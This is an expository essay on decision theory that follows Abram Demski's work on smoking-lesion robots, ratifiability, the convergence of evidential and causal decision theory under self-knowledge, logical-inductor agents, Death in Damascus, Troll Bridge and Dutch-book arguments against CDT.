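In Demski's original case, a smoke-lover that expects to smoke concludes that the hunter will kill it, but it still prefers smoking, at −90, to abstaining, at −100. If it expects to abstain, it thinks it may well survive, but smoking would still be 10 points better, so it wants to switch. Smoking is therefore its only stable choice. A non-smoke-lover always does one point better by abstaining, so that is its only stable choice. This same pattern gave the best average result, −45, when the choice was between policies for all the robots.

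In the suicidal variant, by contrast, smoking and abstaining are both stable choices for a smoke-lover. A non-smoke-lover never chooses to smoke, so a robot that has chosen to smoke can conclude that it is a smoke-lover, and smoking is then worth 10 points more than abstaining. But a smoke-lover that expects to abstain can't rule out being a non-smoke-lover. Its chance of being a smoke-lover is at most 0.5, so smoking looks worth −40 or less, and it abstains.

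Every mug is a stable choice for the football fan, because choosing it is evidence that it is the right one and that the others are wrong. Leaving without a mug is also stable, because it gives him no evidence about his team.

| | EDT | CDT | Stable under CEDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case, smoke-lover | Almost never smokes | Smokes | Smoke |
| Original case, non-smoke-lover | Abstains | Abstains | Abstain |
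| Suicidal variant, smoke-lover | Smokes, if other smoke-lovers do | Abstains | Smoke or abstain |
| Suicidal variant, non-smoke-lover | Abstains | Abstains | Abstain |
| Football fan | Buys a mug | Buys nothing | Any mug, or none |

Demski also considered a computer whose calculations a cosmic ray has disturbed. Suppose that choosing some very strange act is strong evidence of a malfunction, and that a malfunctioning machine ought to shut down. The strange act can't be stable under CEDT, because a machine that updated on having chosen it would prefer to shut down. A machine using CDT might ignore this evidence. Demski doubted that this safeguard would help much in practice, and thought redundant memory and repeated calculations were the proper protection.

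### Choosing among several stable choices

In every case Demski examined, the act he wanted was one of the stable choices, but CEDT didn't always determine which of them to take. For the fan to be nearly always right about his mugs, Demski had to suppose that some further process picks the right stable choice. A bad choice could also be stable. In the suicidal variant, a smoke-lover that expects to abstain has no reason to do anything else, and loses 10 points.

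The obvious remedy is to take the stable choice with the highest expected utility, but Demski feared that this would bring back EDT's mistake. At the end of October he gave an example. Suppose smoke-lovers in the suicidal variant hate being smoke-lovers and assign −1000 to it. If such a robot chooses to smoke, it is sure of its type and expects 10 − 1000 = −990. If all smoke-lovers abstain, it still assigns a 50 percent chance to being a non-smoke-lover, so it expects −500. Selecting by expected utility therefore makes it abstain. But it is a smoke-lover either way, so by abstaining it loses 10 points and only remains ignorant of its type.

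Demski first thought of applying CDT again to choose among the stable acts by their effects. This stops the robot from acting as if it could change its type, but it raises the question of which beliefs to use. With the beliefs it has before choosing, the robot abstains, because it calculates −40 for smoking (leaving out the −1000, which affects both acts equally). If it first updates on which stable choice it will make, it approves of whichever one that is. Demski also mentioned selecting by gain, but this doesn't help either, since abstaining has a gain of 40 and smoking a gain of 10. He concluded that the selection problem apparently has no good answer.

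### Can verdicts about cases justify a rule?

So far, each side has tested rules by whether they choose the right act in a given case. DiGiovanni (2026), in *How to not do decision theory backwards*, argues that this is the wrong way round, and cites Demski's original post as an example. For DiGiovanni, a reason is a consideration that makes an act worth choosing. On this view, the verdict that one should smoke is only a claim that the reasons favour smoking, so it adds no support of its own, however obvious it feels. It can help people discover reasons, which they must then assess on their merits.

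In the ordinary smoking lesion, one of the essay's examples, DiGiovanni feels strongly that one should smoke, and traces this to the idea that choosing isn't about managing the news. But DiGiovanni feels just as strongly that one should cooperate with a copy of oneself in the prisoner's dilemma. The reason to cooperate seems to be that the copy is guaranteed to do the same, and acting on that also sounds like managing the news. Someone who can't find a better reason to cooperate, and who finds the general case for EDT strong enough, may have to accept managing the news after all.

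DiGiovanni doubts that a strong intuition is evidence of good reasons nobody has yet put into words, because people get little feedback on whether their intuitions track such reasons, and nobody has pointed to a track record. The magic sword case gives this doubt some support. A smoke-lover and a good person face the same payoffs, yet Treutlein found it clear that the smoke-lover should smoke, and the commenter found it clear that the good person should leave the sword.

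On this view, an objection to EDT in the original case, or to CDT in the variant, must rest on the reason the smoke-lover should smoke, not on the verdict alone. Isaacs and Levinstein think it far from clear that EDT is irrational once one spells out the intuition behind each theory. The variant suggests its own reason, that an agent shouldn't ignore what its choice reveals about the agent. CEDT combines that reason with CDT's objection to managing the news, and one could accept CEDT on those grounds without consulting any verdicts. The fact that it permits the act Demski wanted in each case would then be no evidence for it.

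Demski's case doesn't rest only on intuition, though, because we can compare the robots' payoffs. DiGiovanni rejects choosing a theory by its performance, arguing that the dispute is over what it means to perform better under uncertainty. That objection seems weak in the original case, where smoke-lovers do better under CDT and no robot does worse. But this gives a designer a reason to build CDT robots. A robot that already follows EDT has to decide whether to smoke, and its own smoking would still be bad news.

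## What follows for agents that can predict their own choices, such as logical inductors?

In his third post on the smoking robots, at the end of October 2017, Demski recognised that CEDT was a reinvention of Richard Jeffrey's ratifiability condition. This condition requires that a choice still look best once the agent knows it has made that choice. Jeffrey wanted it to stop EDT from managing the news, while Demski wanted CDT to use the evidence in an agent's own choice. Demski began to suspect that EDT and CDT recommend nearly the same choices to any agent that knows what it is going to do.

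### Ratifiability

Jeffrey never defined the idea exactly. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, argued that only one formal definition makes sense. Write U(b | a) for the causal expected utility of act b, calculated after updating on the news that the agent will do a. Then a is ratifiable if

U(a | a) ≥ U(b | a) for every available act b.

This is CEDT in another notation. As Skyrms pointed out, U(a | a) is the EDT value of a. The rule differs from EDT only in that it values the other acts using what the agent would believe if it had chosen a.

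A similar-looking rule, proposed by the philosopher Dorothy Edgington in 2011, lacks this comparison. It weights each consequence of an act by the probability, given the act, that the act will help cause it. Mohajeri (2024), in *Conditional causal decision theory reduces to evidential decision theory*, argues that this rule is equivalent to EDT, because each consequence, described in enough detail, includes something that the act brings about. In the smoking lesion, "a short life with the joy of smoking" is partly an effect of smoking, even though the short life isn't. So if the agent smokes, the chance that smoking helps cause this outcome equals the chance that the outcome happens, which is the weight EDT uses. In Mohajeri's example, smokers have a 60 percent risk of cancer and quitters 20 percent. Under Edgington's rule, smoking has a value of 5 and quitting has a value of 8, whether smoking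 causes the cancer or only shares a cause with it.

The result doesn't carry over to CEDT. Edgington's rule compares U(a | a) with U(b | b), as EDT does, while CEDT compares U(a | a) with U(b | a).

### When no single act is stable

Demski had at first overlooked that a problem may have no ratifiable act. For example, suppose an agent plays matching pennies and wins a point if its coin differs from its opponent's. The opponent wants a match and correctly predicts the agent's choice 80 percent of the time. If the agent updates on choosing heads, it expects 0.2 from heads and 0.8 from tails, so it wants to switch. If it updates on choosing tails, it wants to switch back.

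Game theory usually handles this with a mixed strategy, in which the agent chooses probabilities and lets a random device pick the act. If the opponent can predict the probabilities but not the device's output, a 50–50 mixture makes both sides of the coin equally good, so the agent has no reason to change. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such an equilibrium always exists.

This weakens the original demand, because the agent now updates on its strategy rather than on the act it takes. Demski asked whether that wastes evidence. His answer drew on the philosopher James Joyce, who distinguishes what CDT requires an agent to believe from what it requires the agent to do. Demski treated the decision as the agent's settled state of belief about its act, which comes afterwards and may be any act consistent with that state.

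Huttegger's way of reconciling the two theories, in which the agent learns about itself as it deliberates, also has difficulty with unstable problems. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, extended Huttegger's framework to these problems and showed that it can't give a resolute answer under a plausible account of the tickle.

### The robots again

If an EDT agent explores with probability ε and knows its own strategy (how likely it is to take each act), it learns almost nothing new from the act itself, because the only thing left to learn is the outcome of the random device.

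In the robots' original equilibrium, smoke-lovers smoked slightly more often than non-smoke-lovers, so a smoke-lover that knows its own rate also knows its type. It expects −90 from smoking and −100 from abstaining, so it smokes as often as it can. If every smoke-lover abstained except when exploring, both types would have the same strategy, so neither knowing that strategy nor smoking would reveal a robot's type, and the smoke-lovers would start to smoke, as they did before. EDT therefore now recommends that smoke-lovers smoke, as CDT does.

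This is a stronger version of the tickle defence, since the agent only has to predict its own behaviour, whereas Eells's agent had to know its beliefs and desires. Self-knowledge doesn't help in Treutlein's suicidal variant, however, because smoke-lovers that smoke only when exploring still can't tell their type from their strategy, so they keep abstaining under either theory.

### The theorem

Demski later turned this argument into a theorem. He complained that people often give CDT a causal model and EDT a set of probabilities without checking that the two are consistent, so he gave both theories the same Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a probability for each variable given its causes. CDT cuts the arrows leading into the act before comparing the options, while EDT keeps them. The theories can differ only if the act has some cause that the agent hasn't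 observed.

Let D be the mixed strategy the agent selects and A the act that results. The theorem assumes the following:

- The agent gives an act a probability above ε only if that act has the highest expected utility, which an EDT agent calculates by conditioning and a CDT agent by intervening.
- Every act has a probability of at least ε.
- When the agent decides, it already knows which mixed strategy it selects.
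- Nothing except D directly causes A.

Under these assumptions, the mixed strategies that an agent can consistently choose are the same for CDT and EDT.

The proof is a single step of screening off. Since D is the only direct cause of A, an agent that knows D learns nothing from A about the causes of D. For any state s that the act doesn't influence,

P(s | D = d, A = a) = P(s | D = d).

EDT uses the left side and CDT the right, so they calculate the same expected utilities. The other assumptions already apply equally to both theories.

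The theorem doesn't guarantee that two agents will pick the same strategy when several are consistent. It also requires an agent that is indifferent between acts to mix them in exactly the proportions it expects. Demski relaxed this in a version where the agent is only nearly certain of its strategy and its choices vary smoothly with its beliefs. The agent's choice then gives it a little evidence about hidden causes, but less as its self-knowledge improves.

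A more serious doubt is whether the agent would select a mixed strategy by comparing single acts, as the theorem assumes. A commenter pointed out that an EDT agent might instead search through whole strategies and consider what choosing each one would reveal. Demski had already conceded that this would invalidate the conclusion. He excluded it because an agent that is certain of its strategy can't condition on having a different one, but he later called his reasoning on this point "much too fast". This matters because updateless agents, which Demski favours, choose whole policies.

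### What self-knowledge costs

The agreement also makes EDT do badly in the cases that had made it attractive. If the agent in Newcomb's problem knows that it will take only the closed box with probability p, a predictor who knows p but can't foresee the random device fills the box with probability p. Taking one box is then worth $1,000,000 × p, and taking both is worth $1,000 more at any value of p. The EDT agent takes both except when it explores, so p is tiny and the box is almost always empty. In a prisoner's dilemma against a copy that uses different random numbers, the agent already knows how likely the copy is to cooperate. Its own choice gives it no further evidence about what the copy will do, so it defects.

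Demski accepted this and concluded that there is basically one notion of what would happen if an agent acted otherwise, and that agents following either theory arrive at it if they introspect enough. He thought these dilemmas need different tools, such as updateless reasoning and bargaining.

Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, discusses the view of some philosophers that deliberating agents should regard their acts as evidentially independent of the past. An EDT agent that did so would take both boxes whether or not it could predict itself.

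Lewis's objection, that a decision theory should also serve agents who lack self-knowledge, still applies. Demski's reply concerned advanced AI systems, for which he expected no fundamental barrier to introspection, partly because of logical induction.

### LIEDT and LICDT

A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to logical and mathematical statements and improves them over time, so that no efficient trader can exploit it without limit. If an agent is a computer program, what it will do is a mathematical fact, because it is the output of a computation. A trader that found a lasting pattern in the inductor's mistakes about that output could profit indefinitely. The inductor therefore learns to assign well-calibrated probabilities to the agent's acts, and the agent comes to know its own strategy without anyone building in ratifiability.

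LIEDT and LICDT are agents that take their beliefs from a logical inductor. Both explore on a small share of rounds, which the inductor can't predict. On other rounds, LIEDT takes the act with the highest expected utility conditional on taking it. LICDT takes the act with the highest expected utility conditional on taking it while exploring. The rationale is that an act taken at random should have no link to hidden causes, so its results show the effects of the act itself.

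Demski tested both agents on problems where EDT and CDT are supposed to disagree. In his version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor uses the agent's own inductor. If the inductor assigns probability p to one-boxing, one-boxing pays 10p − 1 and two-boxing pays 10p. He proved that LIEDT learns to take both boxes, as CDT would. If the prediction instead always matches the act, one-boxing pays 9 and two-boxing pays 0, and both agents take one box.

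In his version of XOR blackmail, the disaster takes 2 points from the agent and the blackmailer asks for 1. On exploration rounds when the letter arrives, LICDT loses 1 point whenever it pays and 2 whenever it refuses. It therefore learns to pay, as EDT would. If the blackmailer is fallible, both agents refuse. Their behaviour in these problems depends on whether the predictor knows more about the act than the agent does.

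Demski could not prove that the two always behave alike. He called a decision problem fair if it meets two conditions:

- Any two agents whose act probabilities approach the same limits also approach the same expected utility for each act.
- These expected utilities are the same whether the agent takes the act deliberately or while exploring.

If the expected utilities also vary continuously with the act probabilities, the problem has equilibria, and they are the same for LIEDT and LICDT. If either agent settles, it settles on one of these equilibria. But one agent might settle while the other doesn't, or they might settle on different equilibria.

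Demski conjectured something stronger for continuous problems in which each round's payoff depends only on the act taken and on the probabilities that the agent's own inductor gave to its acts. In these problems, any mixed strategy that either LICDT or LIEDT can settle on with some logical inductor is one that the other can settle on with some, possibly different, logical inductor. He proved only a much weaker result, which he called "fairly boring". If each act has a fixed payoff that is the same in every round and for every agent, and no two acts have the same payoff, then both agents end up with the same distribution over acts. Nobody expected the theories to disagree in that case, so the claim that LIEDT and LICDT rarely differ rests mostly on the conjecture and the two test cases.

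### Death in Damascus

The theorem allows only effects of the act to predict the agent's random device. Death in Damascus violates that condition on the ordinary causal picture. A man can stay in Damascus or flee to another city, and Death has foreseen where he will go, even if he decides by tossing a coin, and is waiting for him there.

Suppose survival is worth 100 points and the journey loses the agent 1 point. An EDT agent knows it will die in either city, so it stays and keeps the point. A CDT agent that flees with probability q thinks Death is in the other city with probability q. It values staying at 100q and fleeing at 100(1 − q) − 1. These are equal when q is 0.495, so it flees almost half the time and always expects 49.5 points, although it never survives. Demski made a similar point about matching pennies against an opponent who sees the agent's move. A CDT agent expects half a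 point from playing, so it would turn down a guaranteed quarter of a point in order to play, but it always gets nothing.

Skyrms had already shown that self-knowledge doesn't always make EDT and CDT agree. In his example, a perfect predictor called the Nice Demon prepares a reward of 1 if it foresees act 1 and a reward of 2 if it foresees act 2. EDT always favors act 2. But an agent that has settled on act 1 is sure that the demon prepared for act 1, so CDT values switching at 0 and recommends staying with the smaller reward.

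Demski proposed correcting CDT's causal picture with his Law of Logical Causality. If learning of an event would change the probability an agent gives to its own act, the agent must treat that event as an effect of the act. Under this law, Death's location is an effect of the choice to stay or flee, so a CDT agent stays. A perfect Newcomb predictor's money is also an effect of one-boxing. The robots' type remains a cause, because learning its type doesn't change how a robot that knows its strategy predicts its own act.

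The law does worse in a variant Demski imagined with a trembling hand. Here the lesion acts after the agent has decided, making it more likely to smoke. Learning that it has the lesion then raises the probability the agent assigns to smoking, so under the law the lesion counts as an effect of smoking, which is false. The theorem doesn't apply either, because the act now has a cause besides the strategy.

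Demski replied that agents learn about causes by experimenting. If something secretly influenced their random choices, CDT agents, too, would probably mistake it for an effect of those choices. He admitted that this reply is weak and that the assumption requires "an absurd degree of trust" in the agent's randomization. He therefore tried replacing the mixed strategy with the agent's own estimate of what it will do, which fully determines the act. This removes the random device, but it still requires nearly accurate self-knowledge and excludes a trembling hand.

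XOR blackmail made Demski less optimistic about the whole approach. Experimenting after the letter has arrived would only confirm the correlation between paying and not having termites. Yet paying still seems, in a clear sense, to have no effect on termites. Demski said he didn't know where that sense of causation comes from or whether to trust it.

### Troll Bridge

Agents that reason about their own logic raise another difficulty. In *Troll Bridge*, Demski presents a problem whose main results he credits to Sam Eisenstat. An agent gets 10 points for crossing a bridge and 0 for taking a longer way through a stream. If the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as an inconsistency in its logic, a troll will blow up the bridge and the agent will get −10 points. In the simplest version, the agent takes the act for which it can prove the highest utility. It reasons as follows.

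1. Suppose I can prove that crossing gives −10, and I cross anyway.
2. My program crosses only if I have proved that crossing gives 0 or +10. My logic has then proved two incompatible things, so it is inconsistent.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing does give −10.
4. So if I can prove that crossing gives −10, it does give −10.

By Löb's theorem, any system of this kind that can prove "if P is provable, then P" can also prove P. The agent therefore proves that crossing gives −10, so it takes the stream.

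An agent that relies on proofs may have to be this cautious, because it can't prove its own consistency. But a similar argument works against an EDT agent that uses probabilities and immediately takes any action to which it assigns probability zero. If the troll counts that as a dumb reason, the agent becomes certain that the bridge would explode, no matter how likely it thinks its logic is to be sound. It would give up 10 points to avoid losing a millionth of a point in an explosion. An exploring agent with a logical inductor might cross safely for a long time, then find the proof and stop crossing.

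Demski calls this "the real smoking lesion". The agent avoids crossing because crossing would be a sign of an inner defect, just as an EDT agent avoids smoking. Unlike the robots' behavior, the agent's can't be explained by ignorance of its own preferences.

Troll Bridge doesn't refute the conjecture about LIEDT and LICDT, because a troll that punishes exploration makes the problem unfair in Demski's sense. But it counts against the Law of Logical Causality. An inconsistent agent would cross, so learning whether arithmetic is consistent changes the agent's prediction of whether it will cross. Under the law, the consistency of arithmetic is therefore an effect of crossing the bridge. When a commenter raised this, Demski agreed that the law seems to imply it and that this seems to be why the agent gets into trouble.

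### Should the expectations agree?

Demski also argued that a CDT agent loses money if its causal expectations differ from its evidential ones. In *Dutch-Booking CDT*, an agent facing Death in Damascus can place a side bet as part of the same act as its choice. The bet costs 1 point and pays 3 if the agent survives. While choosing, the CDT agent gives itself a 50 percent chance of survival, so it expects to gain half a point from the bet. Immediately afterwards, it no longer expects to survive and accepts half a point to give up the possible payout, which leaves it with a certain loss of half a point.

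A revised version from 2020 covers any act the agent might take. Suppose CDT values an act at 10 and EDT values it at 0, and the agent gives itself a 10 percent chance of taking it. A bookmaker offers a bet that pays 10 minus the utility the agent gets, and the bet is void if the agent does something else.

Before choosing, the agent uses its ordinary probabilities. It expects a utility of 0 from the act, values the bet at 0.1 × 10 = 1, and buys it for 0.5. While choosing, it uses its causal expectations. It now expects a utility of 10 from the act, so it considers the bet worthless if it takes the act, and the bet is void under any other act. It therefore sells the bet back for 0.25, losing 0.25 whichever act it chooses.

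The possible loss shrinks as the act becomes less likely, and the argument doesn't apply to acts the agent is sure it won't take. A defender of CDT can say that a rational agent knows what it will do, so the theories only need to assign the same value to that act. In Newcomb's problem, they already do so for taking both boxes. Demski answered that real agents are rarely certain of their choices, and that a theory should guide them well too.

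Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, make a related argument. They describe a single choice in which CDT loses money on average and a sequence of choices in which it loses money for certain. Such losses don't settle which theory is better. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, describes a series of choices in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT, and argues that similar cases exist for almost any pair of theories.

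Troll Bridge kept Demski from concluding that agents should simply follow EDT. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), he proposed that an agent's causal expectations should match its conditional ones in real situations, but that it shouldn't calculate the causal expectations from the conditional ones. Suppose an agent's causal expectations are +10 for crossing the bridge and 0 for the stream. These needn't change even if the agent supposes it has proved that crossing is bad, so it would still cross, and for a good reason. The second step of the troll argument therefore fails, the agent never finds the proof, and its conditional expectation for crossing can also stay at +10. Demski had not yet worked out how an agent would learn causal and conditional expectations that agree.
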